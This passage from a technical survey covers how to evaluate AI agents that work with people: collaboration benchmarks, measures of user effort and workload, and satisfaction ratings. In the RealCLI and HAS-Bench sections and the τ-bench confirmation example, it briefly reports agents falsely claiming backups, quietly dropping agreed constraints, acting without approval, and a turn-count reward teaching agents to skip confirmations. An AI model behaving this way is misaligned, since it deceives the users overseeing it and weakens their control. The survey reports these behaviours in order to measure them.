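Whether an undelivered plan deserves a zero depends on what a user would do when the steps ran out. People in the real condition finished every task, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the users' persistence. Those sessions averaged about 42 actions by the person and agent together, so a limit of 30 steps could have cut off simulated sessions that a person would have continued. An evaluator can avoid some of these cutoffs by basing the limit on the length of real sessions. Reporting the delivery rate, the quality of delivered work and the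 average score with undelivered work counted as zero side by side also helps.

Researchers still use the benchmark's tasks. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026), for example, takes all three to study quality together with cost.

### Giving the customer a phone

In the phone-support domain of τ²-bench, a simulated customer might report that mobile data has stopped working. The customer has a mock phone with 30 tools. Half read the phone's state, such as the status bar, and half change it, for example by switching off airplane mode. The agent can look up the account and enable roaming, but it can't operate the phone, so it has to ask the customer to check things, work out what is wrong and explain what to do.

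Each fault comes with code that creates it, code that repairs it and code that tests whether the repair worked. A program combines these into 2,285 tasks and confirms that each has a solution. The benchmark uses 114 of them. An agent succeeds if the phone and account pass the tests at the end, whatever steps it took. This removes a weakness of the original τ-bench, whose designers had to write the correct outcome of every task by hand.

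The tools also limit what the simulated customer can get wrong. When the agent asks whether mobile data is on, the customer model can check the phone and report what it shows, whereas a model with only written instructions might invent an answer. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each of 200 conversations for mistakes by the simulated customer. They found mistakes in 16% of phone-support conversations, compared with 40% in retail and 47% in airline. Mistakes serious enough to prevent success occurred in 6%, 12% and 13%, respectively. The 6% and 12% figures represent only three and six conversations, so the difference between them could be chance. The tasks also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

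An evaluator can also run the phone-support tasks without a customer, giving the agent a written summary of the problem and direct control of the phone. Success on a single attempt was 18 percentage points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini when they had to work through the customer. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving the agent the information up front, because it also changes who operates the phone. In another variant, the agent receives the full list of necessary steps and only has to guide the customer through them, so failures are more likely to come from poor communication than from poor diagnosis.

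In 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the phone-support tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%, but these scores are now far out of date. In August 2026, *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reported 83.6% for an open model with only 14 billion parameters, which had solved 2.6% before training. The training method treats each reaction of the simulated user as feedback on the agent's last action, counting a confirmation in its favour and an objection against it. With the same training but without this feedback, the model solved 26.3%. Because the agent practised on a simulated user, part of the gain may be specific to simulated users.

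Such a high score from a small model fits Stanford AIMS's description of the benchmark as saturated. The banking domain of τ³-bench is much harder, because the agent has to find the relevant rules in an unstructured collection of policies. The same 14-billion-parameter model solved 7.2% of those tasks.

### Tasks a person rescues, and tasks they spoil

HAS-Bench tests what amount and kind of human involvement helps. Its tasks, adapted from existing benchmarks including τ²-bench, cover retail, airline and phone support, coding, research planning and bargaining. An evaluator sets the simulated person's authority on a five-level scale, from an agent working alone to a person in continuous control. The evaluator can also separately allow clarification (supplying missing information), feedback (correcting a draft) and control (approving or stopping an action).

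Its most distinctive measure is the rescue rate, the share of tasks the agent fails alone but completes when a person joins as an equal partner. GPT-4.1 had the highest rate, 65.4%, on the research tasks. It solved 4 of the 30 tasks alone and 20 with a simulated partner, including 17 of the 26 it had failed alone. It also failed one task with the partner that it had solved alone.

The rescue rate doesn't count tasks that an agent solves alone but fails with a partner, so it can make a harmful partner look helpful. On the airline tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 5 of 31 alone and only 3 with a partner. The rescue rate was still 7.7%, because the partner rescued 2 of the 26 failures. The agent must have lost 4 of the 5 tasks it had solved alone. Alongside the rescue rate, evaluators should report the share of tasks solved alone that were lost with a partner.

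Some rescued tasks might also have succeeded without a person. Wu, Huang and colleagues ran each task once per setting, and an agent that fails once may succeed on a second attempt. A second autonomous run would show how often that happens, and only rescues beyond that rate should count as the partner's contribution. In the service domains, some rescues also happen because the agent gets facts that only the customer has.

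For this reason, Wu, Huang and colleagues compared levels of human authority only on coding and research tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 39.1% of the coding tasks alone, 52.2% with an equal partner and 63.5% when that partner also volunteered relevant information at a fixed point. Across both domains, this extra initiative led to success on 27 tasks that the equal partnership had failed, but to failure on 13 that it had solved. In those 13, the help came too early, repeated information the agent already had or distracted it.

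The type of involvement also affected performance. In 35 tasks with an action that needed permission, GPT-4.1 never acted without approval when the person could only approve or stop actions. It avoided acting without approval 51% of the time when the person could only answer questions, and 54% of the time when they could only comment on its work. In tasks with a hidden requirement, answering questions turned 29% of the failures into successes, and commenting on drafts did so for 17%. Allowing every kind of involvement at once did worse than the best single kind in five of the six types of task, though some of the gaps were small.

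All of these people were simulated, and the results depend heavily on how the simulator played them. Changing the simulated person's manner changed GPT-4.1's success rate at bargaining by 63 percentage points. By default, GPT-4.1 also played the person and judged the results, even though it was one of the models being compared. The other four models were already old in July 2026. The benchmark is therefore more useful for varying human involvement than for ranking current models.

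### Scoring collaboration separately from success

Liu and colleagues built RealCLI's tasks from logs of command-line work, such as repairing a service, cleaning data or writing software. Each task includes six situations that test collaboration. The user might change a requirement halfway, state something false about the system, or casually ask for a change that would destroy data. A checklist of 1,658 yes-or-no items across all tasks defines good responses. Claude Opus 4.8 marks each item using the transcript and, for a third of the items, the state of the computer as well. If the agent claims to have made a backup but none exists, Claude marks the item based on the state of the computer, not the agent's claim.

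RealCLI's collaboration score is strict. An agent passes a situation only if it satisfies every applicable item. For each type of situation, it gets 1 if it passes in at least 75% of the tasks where the situation arises, and 0 otherwise. A typical situation arises in about 12 tasks, so an agent that passes in 9 of them gets 1 and an agent that passes in 8 gets 0. RealCLI averages these results within each of five areas: keeping the user informed, accepting direction, checking work and recovering from errors, being honest about risks and limits, and protecting the user from harmful actions. The collaboration score is the mean of the five averages.

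The joint score is the success rate with the user multiplied by the collaboration score. The best result in October 2026 came from Claude Opus 5 running in Terminus-2, one of three harnesses (the software that lets a model operate as an agent). It completed 62.4% of the tasks and scored 60.2% on collaboration, for a joint score of 37.6%. Qwen3.8 Max in the Codex harness was next, at 35.2%. Results should be reported with both the model and the harness, because the harness made a large difference. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 30.7% in Claude Code and 8.0% in Terminus-2. Liu and colleagues also give Claude Opus 5 an overall average of 49.2%, which is best ignored because it mixes success when working alone, success with a user and joint scores.

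Multiplying the success rate by the collaboration score prevents a high success rate from making up for terrible collaboration, but the product doesn't show which of the two is low. In Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 45.5% of the tasks and scored 14.7% on collaboration, while Hy3 completed 28.7% and scored 24.1%. Their joint scores are nearly the same, at 6.7% and 6.9%. A team that reviews all of an agent's work might reasonably prefer GPT-5.6 Sol because it finishes far more tasks. Someone about to give an agent access to important files would want to see the safety results before choosing either.

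The product also can't show how often success and good collaboration occur in the same session. Suppose an agent completes the task in 60 of 100 sessions and collaborates well in 50. The product is 30%, but the number of sessions with both could be anywhere from 10 to 50, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Users care about that number, and evaluators have to count it session by session.

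RealCLI's data allow something close to this count. Among successful sessions with the simulated user, 91% failed at least one applicable collaboration check. This figure may make the agents look worse than they are, because one failed check is enough to put a session in the 91%. An agent with an independent two-in-three chance of handling each of six situations correctly would also mishandle at least one in about 91% of sessions. Reporting the share of situations handled well in successful sessions would be more informative.

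The individual checks are more useful for finding out what goes wrong. Agents followed a series of changing requests in 98.8% of cases, but kept to earlier constraints in only 54.4% and dealt properly with conflicting instructions in 29.3%. When the final files broke an earlier constraint and the conversation could also be checked, the agent had passed every communication check 53.3% of the time. In those cases, the agent responded appropriately to the constraint in conversation but then didn't apply it, a failure that a rater reading only the transcript would miss.

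The average success rate was nearly the same in both versions of the tasks. In Claude Code, it was 47.4% when the agent was given everything at the start and 46.8% when it worked with the user. But 36.5% of the paired runs had different outcomes, with slightly more changing from success to failure than from failure to success. Ordinary variation between runs must account for some of these changes.

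RealCLI has not been tested with people in the user's role. GLM-5.3 plays the user and Claude Opus 4.8 is the judge, and both are also among the models being evaluated. The model that audited the sessions found no harmful mistakes by the simulated user in 98% of them, but this shows only that the simulated user followed its script.

### Starting from real work sessions

SWE-Together builds its tasks from 109 suitable sessions between developers and coding agents, selected from 11,260 recorded ones. The agent being tested starts with the original code and the developer's first request. A simulated developer follows its progress and raises the original developer's later points when they become relevant, but otherwise stays silent. The simulated developer can see the agent's changes to the code but can't edit files or interrupt. Wu, Zhao and colleagues excluded sessions in which the developer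 had written most of the final change, so the benchmark measures delegation more than shared work.

A model scores the final code against a fixed rubric. A separate measure counts how often the simulated developer had to correct the agent, with a mild hint counting as a fifth of a correction. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 63% of runs successful and 1.38 corrections per session, followed by GPT-5.5 with 58% and 1.59. The solutions from the original sessions pass only about 78% of the time, partly because the rubrics include things that code can't show, such as answering a question.

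Across the seven models, success and corrections correlated at −0.92. Wu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that stronger agents need less steering. Some of this correlation is built in, because an agent that gets the code wrong gives the simulated developer more to correct. To check realism, four annotators tried to pick the session with the real developer from each pair. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time, which is not reliably different from guessing.

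Cowork-Gym gives the simulated user more to do. After reading a draft, the user can revise the text or replace a source file, and the agent sees only the user's messages and the changed files. Zou and colleagues built the tasks mainly for training. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on them gained 6.4 points on average across six other benchmarks. Cowork-Gym is a useful source of tasks with changing files, but an evaluator would have to select a test set and make sure that the agent hadn't trained on it.

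### Which benchmark suits which claim

To claim that people prefer the work they do with an agent to the work the agent does alone, an evaluator needs to run Collaborative Gym's real condition with current models. The web application and tasks already exist. To claim synergy, the evaluator also has to add a condition in which people work alone, and should use independent raters.

The phone-support part of τ²-bench is the closest match for a claim that an agent can talk a customer through a procedure. It can still identify a weak agent, but two strong ones may both score near the top. HAS-Bench is suited to deciding where to put human approval or review in a process, provided the evaluator replaces its 2025-era models and counts the spoiled tasks. RealCLI fits a claim that an agent respects limits and changes of mind while using a computer. The result to quote is the relevant area of the collaboration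 score, not the joint score.

SWE-Together can support a claim that one coding agent needs less correction than another when a developer hands over the work. Its results may not apply if developers will edit the code themselves. Liu and colleagues mention SWE-Touch, which covers how agents coordinate with a user's edits as they happen.

Public rankings make it harder to support a claim about which agent is best for a particular group of users. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 89 recorded coding sessions with new agents and found that the top-ranked model depended on how users specified and developed their requests. When 16 users saw replays of their own sessions, 14 changed their ranking of the agents. An organisation with recordings of its staff at work, and permission to use them, can probably learn more from replaying those sessions than from choosing the top agent on a benchmark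 whose users work differently.

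## Measuring the user's effort

SWE-Together's count of corrections is one of the few benchmark results that measure the user's effort. Most scores describe only the finished work, and equally good work can take very different amounts of effort. *From Task Success to Productive Success* analysed sessions in which real people planned trips with an agent, and a model graded the final itineraries. Sessions with the top grade took between 854 and 60,324 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), a difference of about 70 times, counting everything the user wrote and half of what the agent wrote.

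The itinerary doesn't show how much effort the traveller put in. One agent may have asked about the budget before it searched, while another may have chosen hotels the traveller couldn't afford, so that the traveller had to notice the problem, explain it and read the whole plan again.

### Time, turns and words

Elapsed time, from the first request to the finished result, is easy to record and matters to anyone with a deadline. But it includes periods when the user is making little effort, such as a lunch break during which the agent works for forty minutes. Active time leaves out these gaps, and an evaluator can estimate it from typing, scrolling and which window is open, although a person reading a long report without touching the mouse will look idle. Logs are still more reliable than asking people afterwards, since even experienced developers have misjudged whether AI made them faster.

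Time also doesn't measure how hard people worked. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) point out that people under heavy demand may put in extra effort to keep their errors low, so their performance looks normal. It also helps to know how people spent the time. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites an earlier scheme, CUPS, that sorts programmers' time with an AI assistant into 12 activities, such as writing prompts and editing suggestions. This kind of breakdown could show that a new agent saves ten minutes of typing but adds fifteen minutes of checking.

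Counting turns gives a one-word "yes" the same weight as a page of corrections. In *From Tasks to Turns*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) studied how much turns differ in their results. From 85 recorded sessions with real users, they took the state of the work before a user's message and again after the agent had responded to it. A model then finished the task alone from each state. In 409 of 506 comparisons the two final results were equally good, but the later state needed less computing to finish in some cases and more in others. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the user's message, because the agent also worked between the two states, and computing is not a measure of human effort. The results still suggest that turns vary in how much they contribute as well as in how much effort they take.

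Counting words at least separates short turns from long ones. *From Task Success to Productive Success* gives the agent's text half the weight of the user's because people read faster than they write. But users skim some replies, and checking a single contract clause can take longer than reading a page of chat.

Some developers already train agents on such counts. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) measures the user's effort in a conversation as a weighted average of three ratios: turns taken divided by the maximum allowed, text the user wrote divided by a set budget, and text the agent showed the user divided by another budget. Each text ratio is capped at 1, so once an agent has used up the reading budget, showing the user more text adds no penalty. The training reward is the task score minus 0.01 times this average. On a 100-point task scale, even the most laborious conversation loses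 only one point, so any amount of extra questioning increases the reward if it raises the task score by more than that.

Repairs, the messages in which a user corrects a misunderstanding, are a closer measure of the effort a better agent would have spared the user. *From Task Success to Productive Success* compares the quarter of sessions with the best quality for their cost and the quarter with the worst. Users averaged 0.22 repairs per session in the best quarter and 0.83 in the worst. The worst sessions also had roughly twice as many turns, which explains only part of the nearly fourfold difference. Counting repairs misses users who fix the document themselves without telling the agent, and those who never notice the mistake.

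### Steps and interventions

When the user and the agent share a browser or an editor, an evaluator can log who does what. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to do this in a browser extension for web tasks. The agent highlights its next action, such as clicking a link, and carries it out after at most five seconds unless the user objects. The user can pause the agent, take over and later hand back control. The log counts agent steps, human steps and interventions, and shows whether the agent or the user took the last step of the task. A user who pauses the agent once and makes three clicks before handing back control adds one intervention and three human steps.

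Three of the researchers played the users on 27 tasks from WebArena. The step and intervention counts are averages per task:

| Who did the task | Success | Agent steps | Human steps | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and a person | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and a person | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 | 1.15 |
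| A person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 | – |

Working with GPT-4o cut the person's steps from 9.93 to 1.14. The gain in success over a person working alone is less certain, because six percentage points amounts to fewer than two of the 27 tasks. The users had also built the tool, so they knew it unusually well, and both models are now long out of date.

An evaluator needs to count both steps and interventions. Users intervened about 1.6 times as often with Llama as with GPT-4o, and each intervention took more than twice as many steps, so counting only interventions would have made Llama look much less demanding than it was.

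Neither count includes the effort of watching the agent. GPT-4o took about six steps per task, and the user had at most five seconds to check each one before it went ahead. Steps also vary in size, from a click to typing a paragraph into a form. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use a finer unit, the key press. They count the Shift key separately, so typing "Abc" takes four key presses. If the log also records the time of every event, the evaluator can calculate how long the user spent acting and how long the agent's suggestions were on the screen.

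### Asking people about workload

None of these counts shows how hard the work felt. The standard questionnaire for this is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which researchers at the US space agency developed in the 1980s. NASA lets anyone use, translate or modify it without permission. It has six scales:

| Scale | What the person rates | Ends of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required | Low – high |
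| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required | Low – high |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure its pace created | Low – high |
| Performance | How successful the person was, and how satisfied with that | Good – poor |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work to perform at that level | Low – high |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed and discouraged the person felt, as opposed to content and relaxed | Low – high |

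People mark each scale on a line with 20 equal intervals, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. In the original procedure, described in NASA's manual, they also choose from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales the one that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they chose it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

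Suppose someone who has just edited a report with an agent gives these ratings, with weights in brackets: mental demand 70 (5), physical demand 5 (0), temporal demand 40 (2), performance 30 (3), effort 60 (3) and frustration 50 (2). The weighted score is 800/15, or about 53. The plain average is 42.5, because the very low physical demand rating counts as much as each of the others. Most researchers now leave out the weights, which take time to collect and add little. Some report the average and others the sum, which can reach 600, so researchers have to state which they use.

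The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a low mark means success. According to the manual, this order has confused people. An evaluator can check for this confusion by looking for participants who say they failed the task but marked the "good" end.

NASA-TLX can detect extra work caused by how an agent talks. In an experiment by Kuo and colleagues, 54 people solved mysteries by asking a chatbot for files that contained clues. Their total scores averaged 276.5 out of 600 with a plain chatbot and 314.4 with one that restated every request, summarised the file it had just shown and kept inviting the user to take the next step. Each person used both versions, in varying order and with different mysteries. The clues were no harder to understand in the wordier version, so the padding probably caused the 38-point increase.

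Because people use the scales differently, comparisons between one person's own ratings are the most reliable. There is no agreed score above which workload is too high. Each rating covers a whole session, so it can't show which message caused the trouble. An evaluator with both the ratings and a log can look for long pauses and repairs in the sessions that people rated as most frustrating.

### Quality relative to interaction cost

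*From Task Success to Productive Success* combines the result and its cost in a single number for each session, which it calls productivity:

P = z(Q) − z(C)

Here Q is the quality of the result, C is the interaction cost (the user's tokens plus half the agent's), and z converts each into standard deviations above or below the average for that task. A session that produces a plan one standard deviation better than average has a productivity of 1.5 if its interaction cost is half a standard deviation below average, and −1 if its interaction cost is two standard deviations above average. Weighing dialogue costs against task success goes back to PARADISE, a 1997 method for evaluating spoken dialogue systems.

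The data cover four tasks from two datasets. In the sessions from Collaborative Gym, real users planned trips (112 sessions), analysed tables (69) or wrote related-work sections (47), and 184 of these sessions produced a finished result. The researchers also collected 42 sessions in which university students used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a large set of chatbot conversations and show the result in a chart. A model graded each result from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between its grades and human grades was 0.68 for Collaborative Gym and 0.74 for the charts.

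In all four tasks, the user's effort often differed by a factor of 10 to 100 between sessions with the same grade. Longer interaction went with better results in some tasks and worse results in others. The rank correlation between effort and quality was 0.55 for related work, 0.27 for travel planning, −0.13 for data analysis and −0.48 for the charts. These correlations don't establish causation, because students whose analysis was going badly may have kept asking for help. But an evaluator who deducted points for every extra message would mark down many of the best related-work sessions.

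Agents asked the same number of probing questions, 1.81 per session, in the most and least productive quarters of sessions. These questions made up 44% of agents' turns in the most productive quarter and 27% in the least productive, because the productive sessions were shorter. The comparison is therefore weak support for the researchers' conclusion that agents should clarify early so that users have less to repair later, though that may be good advice.

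The productivity score only ranks a session against others on the same task in the same study. It also treats one standard deviation of quality as worth one of effort, which is a value judgment. Replacing tokens with turns, or changing the weight of the agent's text, left the rankings fairly similar, with correlations of at least 0.70, but all of these counts could still miss the thinking behind a short message.

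### Points gained per request

Chen and Chen (2026), in *JarvisBench*, measure cost by how often an agent system asks for the user's judgment. Their benchmark tests an intermediary, called Jarvis, that watches other agents at work. When a decision depends on what the user wants, Jarvis should pause the work, ask one focused question and pass on the answer. There are 20 tasks for single agents and 10 projects in which two or three agents work on related parts. Each result gets a score from 0 to 100, and attention efficiency is the share of that scale gained per request:

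efficiency = (average score with Jarvis − average score without) / (100 × average requests per task)

If the score rises from 45 to 70 after two requests, the efficiency is 25/200, or 0.125. The average gain is 12.5 points per request.

The most efficient intermediary is not necessarily the most useful. In the multi-agent projects, with Claude Opus 4.8 doing the work, GPT-5.6-Sol as Jarvis raised the average score by 28.2 points with 1.00 requests per project, an efficiency of 0.28. DeepSeek V4-Pro raised it by 12.4 points but made 0.30 requests per project, so its efficiency was 0.41. Most people would probably rather answer the additional 0.70 requests per project than give up 15.8 points.

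The 0.41 is also based on only about three requests, an average of 0.30 over ten projects, so at least seven projects had none. Any change in those projects' scores between the two runs was due to chance, or at least not to the user's answers, but it still counts towards the gain.

The ratio doesn't account for how long each answer takes. The efficiency in the example above is 0.125 whether each of the two requests is a ten-second choice between two dates or requires reading a twenty-page draft. The ratio also excludes turns the user takes without being asked. If the agent asks one question and the user interrupts five times to correct it, the same 25-point gain gives an efficiency of 0.25, so the more troublesome agent scores twice as high. Dividing the gain by the user's active minutes would fix both problems, provided the evaluator has real users to time.

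### When more effort is worth it

All of these measures treat effort as something to minimize. In *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (also titled *Completion ≠ Collaboration*), Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent should instead be judged by how its usefulness grows as the user puts in more effort, which they call collaborative effort scaling. An evaluator plots the value of the joint work against the user's effort so far. A good collaborator's curve keeps rising while the user has something to contribute, and it doesn't stay flat for so long that the user gives up.

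Suppose the first draft of a travel plan scores 0.40, stays there for two more rounds, and then rises to 0.60 and finally 0.70. The refinement gain, the best score minus the first draft's score, is 0.30. A user who quits after two rounds without progress leaves with the 0.40 plan. Shen and colleagues call this loss of 0.30 the usability drop.

They tested these measures on Collaborative Gym's travel-planning task, with GPT-4o as the simulated user. All the agents' scores levelled off after about five rounds. Claude 4.0 Sonnet's best score was almost the same with a separate planning step (0.681) as without one (0.680). But a user who left when progress stalled would have lost 0.232 with the planning step and 0.138 without it.

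The refinement gain uses the best version reached during the session, so it can't be negative even if the plan gets worse. Without the planning step, GPT-4o's plans averaged 0.483 in the first draft and 0.479 at the end, yet the refinement gain was 0.024. A large gain can also result from a poor first draft. The largest gain in the experiment, 0.054, came from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose first drafts had the lowest average score, 0.396. An agent that gets the plan right immediately leaves the user nothing to improve, so an evaluator should compare the heights of two curves at the same level of effort as well as their slopes.

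Shen and colleagues object to the simpler rule of preferring whichever agent reaches a given result with the least effort from the user, because it can reward the wrong behaviour. They describe a data scientist whose agent delivers a complete report with hundreds of lines of code. The data scientist does almost nothing, but can't digest the report and misses its incorrect assumptions. Going through the analysis in stages would have taken more effort but might have exposed them. A student who receives finished homework answers also saves effort, but doesn't learn the material.

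Other effort keeps the user in control but usually doesn't improve the result. In τ-bench, the airline's agent must get an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. This extra turn gives the customer a last chance to stop a wrong change, but it adds nothing to the score when the change is right, and an agent trained to use fewer turns would learn to skip it.

The opposite rule, rewarding agents for keeping users engaged, is no safer, because an agent could satisfy it by dragging out the work. The purpose of the user's effort is what matters, and an evaluator can record it by labelling the user's turns. Agents should reduce the effort users spend repeating information and repairing misunderstandings. The evaluator should count decisions, approvals and checks separately, and compare that count with how much the result improved and how serious a mistake would have been.

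### Why a simulated user's turns are weak evidence

Shen and colleagues used the number of rounds with a simulated user as a stand-in for human effort, which they describe as a deliberate oversimplification. A language model answers the fifth redundant question as readily as the first. If the agent asks for a booking number, the model has it in its instructions, but a person may have to search old emails for it. The count also depends on the evaluator's choices, such as whether the simulated user volunteers information and when it may end the conversation. JarvisBench has the same weakness, since a language model answers all of its requests.

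Simulation may work better for the mechanical part of effort. Hu and colleagues had six people and several language-model agents do 84 tasks in terminal programs. Tasks that required many key presses from people also tended to require many from the agents. The time people took was less closely related to the amount of reasoning the agents produced. People and agents had similar overall success rates but often succeeded at different tasks.

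A simulated user can also fill in NASA-TLX, but its answers are not a substitute for people's. Kuo and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro to imagine it was a person, had it do the same tasks as their participants, and asked for its ratings. In the chatbot task, its average ratings correlated at 0.83 with people's across the six scales and the different versions of the task. However, its totals were between 102 and 138 out of 600, while people's were between 276 and 345. The correlation may also overstate how well the model simulates people's ratings, since anyone would expect physical demand to be low in a chat.

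An evaluator with some human ratings can rescale the model's totals, but rescaling doesn't correct the model's ranking of which tasks take more work. In a shopping task, Kuo and colleagues made one website harder by adding constraints, such as items sold only in packs and an address check before checkout, and another harder through poor layout, with product names that appeared only when the pointer was over a picture. People rated the badly laid-out site as 42 points more work, while Gemini rated the site with extra constraints as 34 points more work. Gemini's explanations never mentioned the hidden product names.

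## Measuring satisfaction and how the work was shared

An agent that takes little effort to use can still be unpleasant to work with. If it rewrites a report without asking, the author may have almost nothing to do and yet resent having no say in the changes. Such dissatisfaction can easily go unrecorded in logs and workload scores, so evaluators usually ask the user a few questions at the end of a session.

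### What to ask

An overall satisfaction rating can hide the specific problems a developer needs to fix. In *Kolab*, professionals rated their collaboration with an agent from 1 to 5 on each step of a task, and also scored seven statements about the collaboration. One architect gave an overall 4 to a step in which Claude wrote a design brief, but scored the agent 5 for understanding the task, 3 for being easy to redirect, and 2 for how smoothly the interaction went.

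A short questionnaire could cover four subjects:

| Subject | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How satisfied were you with how you and the agent worked together? | Extremely dissatisfied – extremely satisfied |
| Trust | How likely is it that the result still contains a serious error? | 0–100% |
| Control | Could you change what the agent was doing when you wanted to? | Never – always |
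| Future use | Would you use this agent again for a task like this one? | Definitely not – definitely |

The trust question asks for a probability because high trust is good only if the agent deserves it. Kolab's participants estimated the chance that their final output contained a material error, and an evaluator can compare these estimates with the errors that reviewers find. If users put the chance at 5% and reviewers find material errors in 30% of the outputs, the users trust the agent too much.

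Each question should cover only one thing. One Kolab statement describes the output as accurate, relevant, trustworthy and needing little correction, so someone who got accurate but irrelevant work has no clear answer. Shao and colleagues wrote a description for each point of their satisfaction scale so that different people would mean roughly the same thing by a 3. But every description combines communication with helpfulness, so none fits an agent that communicates well but doesn't help.

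Asking several general questions may give little more information than asking one. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people read 150 customer-service conversations and rate each for satisfaction, respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return. The correlations between these ratings ranged from 0.61 to 0.97, so the five questions mostly measured one general impression. It is probably more useful to ask about particular events, such as whether the agent did anything the user hadn't agreed to.

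### When to ask, and why ratings are high

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each time the agent finished a command, the chat window prompted the user to rate it from one to five stars, so each rating applies to a specific piece of work. However, users rated only about 5% of interactions. The sessions they rated contained more user messages than the rest, so the ratings over-represent long conversations.

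Kolab's participants rated each step after the recording ended, which avoided interrupting the work but relied on memory. Neither this method nor rating during the work catches errors that come to light later. An evaluator testing a refund agent could ask customers again after a week, once they have seen where the money went.

Ratings tend to bunch near the top of the scale. The OpenHands average was 4.07 out of 5, and of Kolab's 435 ratings of individual steps, 54.9% were 5 and 29.7% were 4. The agents may have been good, but the ratings may also be high because of who gave them and which problems they worked on. People who volunteer to work with an agent probably like such tools already, and 37 of Kolab's 50 participants rated their familiarity with generative AI at 8 or more out of 10. The participants also chose their own problems. In a deployed product, frustrated users may leave without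 rating anything.

The wording of the scale may also have raised Kolab's scores. Its 5 meant "satisfied", so anyone with no complaints had reason to choose it. Shao and colleagues reserved 5 for people who were extremely satisfied, and their averages were lower, although they also used a much older agent.

When satisfaction ratings bunch near the top of the scale, improvements are hard to see in the average. Kolab's average satisfaction was 4.32, and only 23 of the 435 ratings were 1 or 2. A better agent that turned all 23 into 4s would eliminate the worst experiences but raise the average by only 0.12. Evaluators should therefore report the share of low ratings alongside the average. They can also avoid the problem by asking people who have tried two agents which one they prefer.

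With enough sessions, star ratings can still show differences between agents. In Chen and colleagues' data, which covered more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users, moving to a stronger model raised satisfaction by 6 to 8%, while changes to the agent's planning or memory changed it by less than 3%. The ratings also did not match benchmark results. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4, another 2025 model, on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of seven groups of tasks.

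### Predicting satisfaction with PARADISE

A developer who knows that users are dissatisfied still has to find out why. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to estimate how much task success and various costs of the dialogue contribute to satisfaction:

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) measures task success, each cᵢ is a cost such as the number of turns or repairs, and N converts a value into standard deviations above or below the average. Linear regression sets the weights α and wᵢ to best predict users' satisfaction ratings. The productivity score in *From Task Success to Productive Success* differs mainly in that it gives quality and cost equal weight by definition.

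To calculate κ, an evaluator lists the details that the agent and the user have to exchange, such as the departure city and the time of a train, and checks how many they got right. The formula then corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of correct details and P(E) is the proportion expected by chance. κ is 1 for a perfect exchange and 0 for one no better than chance.

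Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data for 16 people who each call one of two train timetable services. Service A asks callers to confirm each detail separately. Service B mentions each detail in its next question, so callers object only if it is wrong. Service A gets more details right, with an average κ of 0.83 compared with 0.66 for B, but its calls average 27 repair utterances, compared with about 10 for B.

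In this example, the regression gives task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. Service A is 0.24 standard deviations above the overall average on success and 0.69 above it on repairs, so its performance is:

0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 ≈ −0.44

Service B is equally far from the average in the other direction and scores 0.44. It scores higher even though it gets more details wrong, because the callers in the example dislike repairs so much. With only 16 callers, the difference is not quite statistically significant.

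Call length drops out of this regression partly because longer calls also tend to have more repairs (a correlation of 0.91), so its absence doesn't show that callers are indifferent to length. The formula also adds the effects together, so a repair lowers predicted satisfaction by the same amount whether the call succeeds or fails. Walker and colleagues warn against applying weights from one agent or task to another. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports experiments in which PARADISE could predict ratings but could not distinguish between different groups of users.

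PARADISE's most important assumption for agents is that satisfaction is the right target. Zhou, Sun and colleagues collected ratings that barely differed between failed and successful tasks. A regression on ratings like these would give task success a weight close to zero, and a developer who followed it would make conversations more pleasant and ignore wrong bookings. Evaluators can use PARADISE to learn which aspects of a conversation bother users, but they should still report task success separately.

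### Who took the initiative

The record of a session can show how the partners shared the work without asking anyone. Shao and colleagues measure how evenly they shared the initiative, using what they call initiative entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log_N(pᵢ)

N is the number of partners, and pᵢ is the share of initiative-taking messages that partner i sent. If two partners split these messages 80/20, H = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2), or about 0.72. An even split gives 1, and H is 0 if either partner never takes the initiative.

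A message counts as taking the initiative if it proposes what to do next, or if it offers concrete information or asks a concrete question to establish a shared understanding. Answering a question doesn't count. In a session about planning a week in London, the user took the initiative six times and the agent five, so H was 0.99. In another, about birth rates during the COVID-19 pandemic, the agent took it five times and the user only answered, so H was 0. H would also have been 0 if the user had taken all the initiative, so an evaluator should also report the agent's share of it.

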